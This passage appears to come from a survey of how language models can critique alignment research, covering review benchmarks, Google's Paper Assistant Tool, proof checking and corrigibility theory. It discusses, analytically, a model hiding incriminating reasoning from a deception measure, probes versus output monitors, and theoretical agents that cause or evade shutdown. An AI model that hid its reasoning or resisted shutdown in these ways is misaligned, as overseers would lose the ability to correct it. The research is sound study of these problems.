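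Despite this result, the reviewers may have mentioned some of the faults. Real reviews varied a great deal even after a harmless edit, with only 27% to 57% of the points in two reviews common to both, depending on the system. With that much variation, the method could miss a reviewer that caught some of the faults. The human annotators who checked the edits also often disagreed about whether an edit made the paper unsound. The models are old by now, and the most capable are from the generation of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

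Newer evidence is more encouraging. In the AAAI-26 tests, a single request found 61% of errors in correctness but only 35% of errors in the paper's story, which covers whether the evidence supports the main claims. The full system found 76% and 67%, respectively. Story errors also include faults in how a paper frames its problem, so these figures don't measure unsupported claims alone. They still suggest that models catch many more unsupported claims when asked about them separately. Merging the answers can lose some of the errors found, though. The significance stage found 53% of the errors in significance, but the final reviews included only 45%.

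In a benchmark from the company Sakana AI, whether a model caught an error also depended on where in the argument it lay. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, mapped the claims, evidence and methods in 257 conference papers and planted 1,164 contradictions at different distances from the main claims. Their own system has Claude Sonnet 4 outline the paper, read it again in detail and then write a review. When it wrote four reviews of each paper, more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims were caught in at least one review. The rate fell with distance from those claims. This could happen even if the model did not understand which claims mattered most, because authors tend to repeat their main claims, so a contradiction there may clash with more of the text.

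The same system did much worse on real errors. On papers that their authors had withdrawn, it raised a problem similar to the one in the withdrawal note in 26% of cases and matched the note exactly in 16%. Most of these papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, and some of the notes were too vague to match, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for machine learning. Even so, planted errors may well be easier to find than natural ones. Human raters judged that 34% of 50 planted contradictions did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences.

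### What carries over to alignment papers

Much of an empirical alignment paper is ordinary machine learning, with baselines, statistics and tables, and there is little reason to expect models to be worse at checking those parts. Criticism is harder when researchers infer a property such as deception from what they measured. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes how safety scores can improve while the property they are meant to measure remains uncertain.

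Suppose researchers train a model to be more truthful and report that deception fell from 12% of conversations to 3%. They count a conversation as deceptive if the model's answer contradicts the reasoning it wrote beforehand. A reviewer might make any of these objections:

- The results table gives 4%, but the abstract gives 3%.
- The training may have taught the model to leave incriminating sentences out of its written reasoning. Contradictions would then become rarer even if the model misled users as often as before.
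- An answer that contradicts the model's reasoning is not deception unless the model intended to mislead.

The audit by Zubeldia and colleagues gives a fair idea of how often models would catch the mismatch between 3% and 4%. There is less evidence on how often they would catch a broken link, such as the one identified by the objection about hidden reasoning, but the researchers could test that objection by comparing the model's answers with the facts. The objection about intention is conceptual. Nobody can plant it as an error and count how many reviewers find it, because researchers disagree about whether deception requires intention. The word "goal" raises a similar problem. One researcher may say a model has a goal if it reliably steers towards an outcome in a single test environment, while another may require the same behaviour in unfamiliar environments.

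A model can question the definitions in almost any alignment paper, so the objection is generic unless the critic shows that the paper's conclusion depends on the disputed meaning. In the example, the question of intention would matter a great deal if the researchers concluded that the model is now less likely to plot against its developers, but would hardly matter if they claimed only that contradictions became rarer.

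None of the planted-error studies above focuses on alignment papers. *ReviewerToo* (2025) reproduces a review of a paper about weaknesses in models' safety training, but one review isn't enough to measure how often a reviewer is right. Systems built for conferences may also handle the alignment literature badly. AAAI-26 instructed its model to ignore preprints and other work that hadn't been peer reviewed when it looked for related research, which would exclude influential alignment essays such as Thornley's and Carlsmith's.

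### A procedure for authors

The evidence suggests that asking a model narrow questions about particular claims works better than asking it for a general review. The steps below show how an author could do this, using the invented deception study as an example.

1. List the claims. Write down the main finding, the conclusions that support it and the results that support each conclusion. Here the finding is that training made the model less deceptive, the conclusion is that it contradicts its reasoning less often, and the result is the fall from 12% to 3%. A model can draft the list, but the author should correct it. When Dycke and Gurevych had people check a model's summaries of such items, 77% were accurate.
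2. For each claim, ask what result would break it and whether the paper rules that result out. In the example, the finding would fail if false answers were as common after training as before. Ask about each claim in a separate conversation and keep all the answers, since a merged review may omit some of them.
3. Demand a quoted location for every objection, and discard the objection if the quotation does not appear in the paper. Skepthical applies this rule to numerical problems that it cannot check with code. If the objection is that something is missing, such as a control experiment, the model should quote the claim that needs it.
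4. Rank the objections by consequence, that is, by centrality multiplied by strength. The author should do this personally and read the whole list, because GPT-5 put the planted error first in only 9% of the *FLAWS* papers.
5. Check the important objections by hand. Recalculate the numbers, rework the mathematics and look at the raw data. In the example, the author could take answers from before and after training and have someone compare them with the facts without seeing the model's reasoning or knowing which version gave which answer.

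If the model finds nothing serious, the author can plant an error of the relevant kind in a copy of the paper and run the same prompts again. If the model misses the planted error, its failure to find similar errors in the original gives little reassurance.

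## Judging an experiment before it is run

A researcher who shows a model a plan for an experiment may want to know whether the experiment would support its claim, or whether it is worth doing. These judgements can differ because a carefully controlled study can address an unimportant question, and a study of an urgent question can have a confound, meaning a second difference between the conditions that could explain the result. Two benchmarks from 2026 test these judgements separately, and the best models are much better at judging soundness than worth.

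### Would the experiment support its claim?

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of proposals and asked which one in each pair was more methodologically sound. One proposal described an experiment from a paper that a leading machine-learning conference chose for a talk or spotlight between 2024 and 2026. The other was the same proposal with one flaw added.

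Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the construction. It extracted the facts about a central experiment, such as its data, controls and metrics, and marked as unspecified anything the paper did not state. It then rewrote these facts as a proposal, planned a flaw and made a small edit to introduce it. The median proposal is about 1,050 words, and the median edit changes 2% of the text, or roughly 20 words.

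Models then checked each pair and passed it only if the edit departed from the paper, would change what the researchers did, created a flaw that a reader could detect without the paper, and left no clue in the wording. Ebadian and colleagues also removed pairs that some models had already solved, which left 1,858. Because of this last filter, the scores probably understate how often models notice flaws of this kind.

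The flaws fall into eight categories. The table illustrates six of them with an invented study of whether a probe of a model's internal activity detects lies better than a monitor that reads only the model's answers.

| Flaw | How it could spoil the invented study |
|---|---|
| Confounded comparison | The team tests the probe on one model and the monitor on another. |
| Blocked mechanism | Every lie in the test is obvious from the answer alone, so access to internal activity cannot help. |
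| Measurement mismatch | The team counts how many answers each method flags, without checking whether those answers were lies. |
| Unfair comparison | The team tunes the probe carefully and leaves the monitor on its default settings. |
| Unmet theoretical prerequisite | The team relies on an error bound for independent examples, but all its examples come from one conversation. |
| Data leakage | Some of the test answers also appear in the probe's training data. |

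Confounded comparisons make up 20.5% of the pairs and data leakage only 2.8%.

Each model saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose the original both times. A model that guessed at random would score 25%, and one that always picked the first proposal would score zero. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer on 7.8% of the pairs. It scored about 79% when Opus 5's answers were used for those pairs, and 73.5% when refusals counted as errors. When each order was scored separately, the two models were right 86% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

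People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs to check the labels. They first chose between the proposals without knowing which was the original, then saw the planted flaw and judged whether it was real and consequential. The researchers estimate from these verdicts that 86% of the benchmark's pairs are valid. In most of the other cases, reviewers agreed that the edit changed the method but thought the new version might be a reasonable alternative. Even a perfect judge would therefore miss some pairs and might score about 90%.

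When choosing blind, the reviewers picked the original only 59% of the time, which suggests that many of these flaws are hard for trained people to notice too. The figure is not a fair measure of human ability, however, because the sample contained many pairs that models had got wrong and the choice was mainly meant to prepare the reviewers for the verdict.

### Why models choose the flawed design

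Models often notice the planted flaw and choose the flawed proposal anyway. On 871 pairs, nearly half the benchmark, Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one of the two orders in which the proposals were shown. Another model compared the reasoning behind those 871 correct answers with a description of the flaw. In 92% of them, Opus 4.6 had identified the flaw and correctly explained why it mattered, yet it picked the flawed proposal when the order was reversed. It scored only 43% overall, although it had planted the flaws itself.

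When a model is right in only one order, it is often the order that puts the original first. The researchers have no clear explanation, but suspect that reading the flawed version first affects how a model judges the original. In one example, the flawed proposal left certain failures out of its win-rate calculation. A model wrote that this exclusion "raises a red flag" when it read the original first, but when it read the flawed version first, it approved of the exclusion, saying that it "isolates the oversight interaction".

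Other errors come from treating a superficial feature as a sign of quality:

- Specificity taken for rigour. One flawed proposal used captions that leaked supervision, meaning information the method should not have had. The model called the leak minor and "explicitly disclosed which is preferable to an unspecified procedure".
- Convention taken for validity. A model preferred a flawed proposal because it "explicitly aligns with common practice in visual RL" (reinforcement learning from images), and criticised the original as less standard. A common practice can still be wrong for the claim at hand.
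- A plausible reason taken for a good one. Models sometimes repeated the flawed proposal's own justification as evidence in its favour.

An author could trigger these errors by accident. Adding detail and a confident justification to a doubtful step may make a model more likely to accept it, even though the step is no less doubtful.

Better prompts corrected many of the errors. On 896 harder pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved when the prompt stated that one design had a flaw, and improved most when it also named the category of flaw. They also did better when they received separate reviews of the two designs, with the concerns sorted by severity and no hint that anyone had tampered with either design. Authors who don't know what kind of mistake they have made can ask a model about each category in turn. This would probably produce some false alarms, which the test did not measure.

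Authors also usually have only one version of a proposal. When models scored each proposal alone from 0 to 100, Opus 5 was again the best, but it scored the original above the flawed version in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than in direct comparison, and rubrics written for each experiment did not close the gap. Real proposals may also have several flaws at once, or flaws that nobody can confirm without running the experiment. A model's approval of a single proposal is therefore weak evidence that the design is sound.

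### Is the experiment worth doing?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can predict which empirical AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. They started with 93 proposals that professional researchers had pitched to Anthropic's Fellows Program, which funds four-month projects, and had Opus 4.6 infer questions that might have motivated them. One question was what research would help when defences do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45 in total. It then had Opus 4.6 write new proposals to answer each question, and kept three per question.

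Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals. For each question, four of them scored each proposal from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (what a full-time alignment researcher might propose). They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They worked alone at first, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher had the same preference 53% of the time, little better than chance. Discussion did not increase overall agreement with people outside the conversation, which was 49% afterwards. But among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, this agreement rose from 59% to 68%. Averaging the two partners' original scores did not have this effect, so the conversations seem to have added something beyond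 combining the scores.

Part of what they added was the correction of plain mistakes. A model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause, and in 17% of them one researcher had misread the proposal. Many of the others were harder to resolve:

- In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise.
- In 21%, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and tractability. For example, one researcher liked a proposal as the simplest first step, and the other marked it down for lacking novelty. They discussed it and kept their rankings.

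To get a clearer target, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion, with strong confidence in both judgements. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and they treated the confident researcher's preference in each pair as the correct answer. Scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person agreed with it 77% of the time. This figure is the benchmark's expert ceiling, an estimate of the best score a model can be expected to reach given how far experts agree with each other. A more common method, which requires one other researcher to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs. The labels also depend heavily on a few people, since one researcher supplied 38 of them.

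### How the models scored

Guessing would score 50% on TASTE. Fable 5 scored 60%, Moonshot's Kimi K3 59% and xAI's Grok 4.5 58%. Opus 5 scored 51%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. Because there are so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, and only Fable 5's was distinguishable from chance, and only narrowly.

That margin could be luck. If all 19 models had guessed at random, the best would have scored about 60% nearly half the time. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing. Its score also held up, at 62%, on the 52 pairs left after the team removed every pair containing one of four proposals that each appeared ten times. On those 52 pairs, the estimate for researchers fell to about 70%, and Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, fell from 56% to 40%.

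The comparison with researchers is also uneven. The researchers had talked the proposals over with a partner, but had only about six minutes per proposal before that discussion. Each model answered alone. Nobody carried out the projects, so the labels reflect what researchers preferred, which may not be what would have helped most.

Even other researchers' preferences are hard to predict, as an earlier trial by the same team illustrates. In December 2025, the team chose its two favourites from 40 model-written proposals and entered them anonymously in a selection round for the Fellows Program. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

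As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published TASTE scores for models released after July. In November, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It is still unclear whether Mythos 5.2 is also better at choosing projects, where the right answer is much harder to verify.

### The order of the proposals and the question behind them

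For TASTE, each model estimated the probability that one of two proposals would be preferred, and the team averaged its answers over both orders. Reversing the order changed the estimate by an average of 25 percentage points for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max and 24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of Gemini's change was randomness, because its answers also changed by 19 points when it saw the same pair again in the same order. Fable 5's answers changed by only 4 points, whether the order was reversed or repeated. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, even after averaging.

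Models showed a different bias in the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Under the rubric, models and researchers were both supposed to ignore how well a proposal answered the question, because all the proposals did so well enough. Models still based 42% of their written justifications mainly on this criterion, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. The two right-hand columns of the table cover these 18 pairs, with and without the question shown to the model, and the other columns cover all 92 pairs. All figures in the table are percentages of pairs on which the model agreed with the label.

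| Model | No rubric | Rubric | Rubric and example ratings | Same question, visible | Same question, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 59 | 31 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 66 | 33 | 53 |
| Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 | 53 | 33 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 48 | 54 | 28 | 50 |
| Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 41 | 22 | 39 |

These five models agreed with the researchers less often than chance when they could see the question. Hiding the question raised their scores by 17 points on average, but only to around chance. Other researchers agreed with the labels on 82% of these pairs. When the proposals came from different questions, hiding the question left the five models' average unchanged and lowered Fable 5's score from 69% to 61%.

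### A sound design for the wrong project

A model can thus spot a confound and still be unable to judge which project matters. Opus 5 was one of the two best models at picking the sounder design, but it was close to chance at picking the better project. The gap between its scores on the two benchmarks is only a rough measure of the difference between these skills, because the tasks differ in other ways. Tampered ML shows a model two almost identical texts, so it can focus on the few words that differ, whereas TASTE usually shows it two unrelated projects.

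Another, more basic reason to expect a difference is that judging a project's value takes more outside knowledge than finding flaws in its design. A model needs little beyond the proposal to notice that a control group received less training. To judge whether the project is worth four months, it would have to know what others have already tried, how future systems are likely to behave and whether any possible result would change what people do. Some of these are conceptual questions, even though the project is an experiment.

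Baig and colleagues found a sign of this when they asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important. The models' answers correlated strongly with their own preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty correlated better with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51), yet seemed to have little influence on which proposals the models preferred.

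Models also seem to have trouble setting priorities when they do research themselves. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task and saw it make poor choices about which measures of success and which information to focus on.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) complicates this account. The researchers gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with papers that the same research communities published in 2026. They concluded that models had less trouble finding a field's directions than turning them into concrete approaches. This is compatible with the TASTE results, since a model can know what a field is working on without knowing which of those projects are worth the time. But it also means that a model may suggest a sensible topic and still suggest a poor way to study it.

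### How to ask about a proposal

When the question is whether the design is sound:

- Give the model two versions to compare. An author with a single design can write out the main alternative to a doubtful choice, such as a different control group, and ask which version better supports the claim.
- Ask again in a new conversation with the order reversed. If the answer changes, ignore both verdicts but keep the objections, because the flaw that the model named in one order may well be real.
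- Ask separately about confounds, leakage, unfair tuning and the other categories. If the model defends a step as standard practice or clearly documented, ask why the step is valid for this particular claim.

When the question is which project to pursue:

- If the proposals answer the same question, leave the question out of the prompt. If they answer different ones, it is better to include it.
- Supply a rubric. The one for TASTE described the time, staff and budget available and gave a meaning to each score. It told readers to mark down work that added nothing to a published paper and to overlook faults that are easy to fix, such as the choice of dataset. It raised Fable 5's score by 14 points and Opus 4.8's by 15, but made almost no difference to Kimi K3 or GPT-5.6 Sol.
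- Be careful with examples of past ratings. They helped Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol but lowered Opus 5's score from 51% to 41%. Models often used them to guess at a rater's habits. One justification began by describing a researcher as "a conservative scorer who clusters at 3". An author who supplies their own past ratings may just get their own preferences back.
- Ask which earlier work each proposal overlaps with, and check the answer. A model's view of what is new may be more useful than its view of what is important, which the author should get from colleagues who know the area.

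## Checking proofs and formal models

Language models do well at finding errors in proofs. A reader who knows the mathematics can see from the text when a step does not follow, without running an experiment, and a counterexample usually settles the question. But theoretical alignment papers usually present a theorem as a result about some concept, such as agency, and a reader can verify every line of the proof without learning whether the theorem captures that concept.

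### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

A model needs a lot of written reasoning to verify a difficult proof, and may run out of room before it reaches the end of the paper. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) explains why running the model many times and pooling the results works badly. Suppose a paper contains a critical error, and each run lists ten possible problems, with a 10% chance that the error is among them. Ten runs produce about 100 alleged problems, of which on average one is the critical error, and someone has to check them all to find it. If the runs are independent, there is also a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of them found it. Separate runs may also examine the same pages and neglect others.

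The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which runs on Google's Gemini models, divides the work into four steps:

1. Segmenting. A model divides the paper into groups of pages with a common theme, such as theory or experiments. The groups can overlap and need not be consecutive, so a theorem on page 4 can go with its proof on page 30.
2. Compute budget. The same model decides how much computation each segment gets. A dense proof gets more than an introduction.
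3. Deep review. Separate reviewing agents check the segments. Each has the whole paper for context but concentrates on its own part, and coordinates many model calls to examine it.
4. Synthesis. A final agent merges the reports and removes duplicates. It also searches the web to catch references to papers or theorems that do not exist.

Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on 26 papers in mathematics and computer science, which contained 29 errors in equations or proofs that later led to corrections or retractions. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%), and PAT, using the same model, found 26 (89.7%). A model judged whether each report described the known error, and one of the researchers checked every grade. In a paper on dual Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

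These errors occurred naturally, so the result does not depend on planted errors, which may be easier to find. PAT also did far better than Sakana AI's system did on withdrawn papers, though the two tests are not directly comparable. But the sample is small, and the corrections were public, so the model may have seen some of them in training. The researchers did not report how many false alarms came with the 26 correct findings. They also compared PAT with one call rather than ten pooled calls, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation and not from how PAT organises it.

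### The same tool on theory and on machine learning

Google offered PAT to authors submitting to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, in November 2025, and to authors submitting to ICML in January 2026. Authors could get one review of their paper before the deadline, and nobody involved in the conferences' reviewing saw the review. The surveys that followed come closest to comparing one tool's performance on theory and on machine learning. In the table, a substantive theory gap is one that took the authors more than an hour to fix.

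| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Most or all of the comments were factually correct | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| PAT found a substantive theory gap | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of PAT | not given | 31% |

ICML papers may contain more theory gaps for PAT to find, since Jayaram and colleagues suggest that they are less rigorous. The two conferences also used different versions of the tool. The STOC version looked only for faults in the mathematics, while the ICML version also looked for confounds and missing experiments. The results therefore don't show that PAT is three times as good at finding theory gaps in machine-learning papers.

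The respondents were also self-selected. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) states that the published STOC figures cover only authors who agreed to publication. ICML's own account, *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad et al.), reports 869 responses for roughly 4,500 papers. It notes that the 35.4% covers only authors whose papers contained theory, and the 31% only those whose papers contained experiments. It also gives the share who found the feedback very or mostly helpful as 73.3%, not 90.7%, so small differences between the columns mean little.

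In both groups, more than a third of authors did not call the feedback mostly correct, yet most found it helpful. This makes sense if authors can quickly dismiss a false complaint about their own proof, and if finding a real error justifies checking many false ones. One author said PAT had found "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", which took seven or eight new pages to repair. A reader who knows the proof less well would take longer to dismiss the false complaints. The organisers of another conference, ICLR, offered a newer version in September 2026. In *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues still warned that it might flag correct statements and miss real flaws.

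### Mistakes in published papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues. One call to the model listed possible mistakes and another tried to remove the false ones. This checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, 54% of them in the mathematics. Members of the team examined 316 of the alleged mistakes and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers. The checker found 60% of these errors, including two thirds of the mathematical ones.

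The 83.2% figure is hard to reconcile with the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues, in which two thirds of the stronger systems' objections to mathematics in clean machine-learning papers were false. The difference may be partly because Bianchi and colleagues counted every kind of mistake, including typos and wrong cross-references, and drew their sample from papers in which the checker had already reported something serious. An author can't safely assume that either rate applies to their own paper.

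Some of the confirmed mistakes were serious. One published theorem was about a method that summarises a graph (a set of nodes, some of them linked) as a collection of numbers. It stated that, under certain conditions, two different graphs never get the same summary. The checker flagged that the proof moved from "the summaries are equal" to "the nodes are equal" without justification. A human reviewer then found a counterexample, which showed that the theorem itself was false. It uses two graphs, each with two unlinked nodes, labelled 0 and 2 in the first graph and 1 and 3 in the second. The method keeps the old labels and adds new ones, and the conditions allow the new labels to come from a rule that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The first graph then gives 0, 2, 1, 3 and the second gives 1, 3, 0, 2, which are the same numbers in a different order.

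The false alarms often had mundane causes. One paper clearly defined Z as a vector of probabilities, but the checker flagged it, probably because Z usually stands for something else. In another, the PDF-to-text conversion dropped a square root, so a correct rate of 1/√n looked like an incorrect 1/n. Only 157 of the 207 repairs the checker proposed were right, so these needed checking too.

### Decision theory with settled answers

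Some theoretical work applies a formal theory to a described situation and has no long proofs. DTBench, one component of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, tests this skill on problems where an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents, or accurate predictors, will do. In the best-known case, Newcomb's problem, you can take only a closed box or also take an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time.

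Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about what is in the closed box. Taking that box alone is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the theory recommends taking one. Causal decision theory counts only what your choice can cause. The contents of the closed box are already fixed and taking both always adds $1,000, so the theory recommends taking both.

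Philosophers agree on what each decision theory recommends, but still disagree about the conceptual question of which theory is right. DTBench separates the two questions. Epoch AI explains that 407 of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions have objectively correct answers, while another 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model itself would take one box, and do not count towards the score. Guessing would score 40% on the 407 questions, and Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 scored 98%.

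A model with that score should know enough to notice when a draft misstates what a theory implies. DTBench does not test whether it would, because the questions are short and name the issue, while an author's mistake may be in the middle of a long argument, with nothing pointing to it.

### Whether the theorem fits the concept

Authors who want more certainty than a language model can offer can write their proof for a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies each step mechanically. The Lean manual warns that this check means something only if the formal statement corresponds to its intended meaning. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* gives the example of a user who defines some complicated statement, names it TheRiemannHypothesis and proves it, without having proved anything about the Riemann hypothesis.

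In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a version of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős in Lean. In a forum thread, Lean Zulip's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that the first step was to confirm that the statement was correct. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis when stating the problem, which made it follow from a known result. The proof was valid, but it solved an easier version of the problem. In Epoch AI's benchmark of open conjectures, software checks the proofs, but a mathematician reviewed each statement that a machine had translated into Lean.

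Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a formal statement matches a problem they already understand. Alignment researchers often have only an informal idea to compare a formal definition with, and they may disagree about what that idea includes.

### A theorem about the shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. They study a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button, and look for a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number for the agent to maximise) that meets five requirements:

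1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In their model, the agent takes an action a, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. Let N be the utility function for its normal goal and S one that rewards shutting down. Write v(a) for the average value of N that the agent expects after action a if nobody presses the button. One proposal, utility indifference, gives the agent

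- N, if nobody presses the button,
- S + v(a) − (the average S it expects after a if someone does), if someone presses it.

The two S terms cancel on average, so the agent expects v(a) whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore always chooses the action with the highest v(a) and would not give up any of that value to make a press more or less likely. Soares and colleagues prove this, and the result may seem to establish requirements 2 and 3.

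They then describe a coin toss worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. If the agent only watches, v(a) is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so v(a) is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm and causes its own shutdown half the time, which violates requirement 3.

The theorem is still true, and it implies this behaviour, because building the arm is the action with the highest v(a). Reading "will not give up any v(a) to change the chance of a press" as "has no incentive to cause a press" would be a mistake. The agent gives up no v(a) by building the arm, because the arm raises v(a) by making bad luck coincide with a shutdown.

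| Question | Could a proof checker settle it? |
|---|---|
| Does the agent always choose the action with the highest v(a)? | Yes |
| Is v(a) equal to 10 if the agent builds the arm? | Yes |
| Does building the arm count as the behaviour that requirement 3 should exclude? | No |
| Do the five requirements capture corrigibility? | No |
| What should "shut down" mean for an agent that is halfway through constructing a building? | No |

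The same theorem rules out requirement 4. Suppose the agent needs software for heavy machinery. Software that obeys the button gives a v(a) of 9.99, and software that ignores it gives 10, but with the second the agent would lose 1,000 units of S if someone pressed the button. The agent chooses the second because the formula compensates it for the whole loss of S. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain in v(a) and however large the loss of S.

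A reviewer who checked only the proofs would have found nothing wrong. Coming up with the arm took a different skill, although anyone can check the arithmetic once somebody has described it. No published benchmark appears to measure how often models come up with such cases themselves.

### Later definitions and their gaps

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, took another approach, modelling a robot that tries to do what a human wants but is uncertain what that is. Suppose the robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the human. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot lets the human decide, a rational human will allow the good action and switch the robot off before the bad one, so waiting is worth 5 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, such a robot never gains by disabling its off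 switch.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) accepts the theorem but objects that it assumes the robot's model of human values contains no serious errors. In Carey's example, an action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, and there is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the robot read the −50 as 54. The faulty robot takes the action whatever the human says and ignores a command to shut down. People want an off switch because they may have made such a mistake, so the theorem does not cover the case that matters most. The objection is specific because Carey shows that the result can reverse without this assumption.

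In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) later proposed their own definition, "shutdown instructability". The agent must shut down when told to, ensure that the human asks for this whenever it is needed, and never make shutdown harmful on balance. They prove that such an agent does the human no harm on average, but acknowledge that the definition permits some manipulation. For example, an agent that cures cancer could manipulate the human into giving it more computing power and still meet the definition, because the human would be better off letting it continue. Their definition covers only the agent's behaviour and its consequences, whereas the original idea was partly about what the agent attempts.

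*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no agent maximising a single reward can meet all five requirements throughout a certain class of environments, in which the agent can permanently replace its own rewards with higher ones. Anyone applying the result to a real system first has to decide whether that system could do anything comparable.

### How to ask about formal work

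- Ask about one lemma at a time, but supply the whole paper. Request the exact step that fails, along with a counterexample or the missing assumption, and work through the counterexample by hand or in code.
- Supply the source text of the equations if possible, since PDF conversion can introduce errors.
- To test a definition, ask for the simplest case that satisfies it and yet is clearly not an instance of the concept, then for the reverse. The author can verify the calculation, but whether the case really counts against the definition is a matter of judgement.
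- Ask which assumption would reverse the result if it were slightly false, and ignore any answer that comes without an example.
- If there is a Lean version, have someone who did not write it translate the formal statement back into ordinary language, and compare that with the claim in the abstract.

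## Rating objections to a conceptual argument

A counterexample can usually convince everyone that a proof has a gap. Most objections to conceptual arguments can't be tested this way, so researchers check whether a model agrees with careful human readers about which objections are good. Models have improved steadily at this since late 2024, but the best still fall short of the estimated expert ceiling. At least some models also rate bad objections far too highly, particularly those that other models wrote.

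A rater has to judge an objection against the text it attacks. Cooper and colleagues imagine that Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare. Bob objects that our intuitions about cases such as the trolley problem seem to depend on more than consequences, and that utilitarianism has trouble with infinite amounts of value. Both objections are sensible if Alice has only stated the theory. But if she defends it only for finite cases, the objection about infinity is nearly irrelevant, and if she has already dealt with the theory's counterintuitive implications, a brief mention of the trolley problem is weak. A model that rates objections highly because they are well known would overrate both in these cases.

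### Scoring a judge by its rankings

One way to test a model is to average the squared differences between its scores for critiques and the experts' scores, but this rewards caution as well as judgement. Suppose the experts gave every critique either 0 or 1, and a model chose the right number 80% of the time. Its average squared error would be 0.20. If it answered 0.17 and 0.83 instead of 0 and 1, its error would fall to 0.16, even though it would be no better at telling good critiques from bad. In 2025, only a few frontier models did better on this measure than a judge that gave every critique the dataset's average score of just over 0.3.

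For their main comparison that year, Cooper and colleagues therefore used a "weighted pairwise ranking error", which depends only on how a model ranks critiques of the same position. The error for a pair of critiques is zero if the model and the expert agree on which is better, and the difference between the expert's two scores if they disagree. For example, if the expert gave 0.45 and 0.43, the error is 0.02 if the model reverses the order and 0.01 if it scores them equally. The researchers average these errors over all the pairs for a position, and then over all positions.

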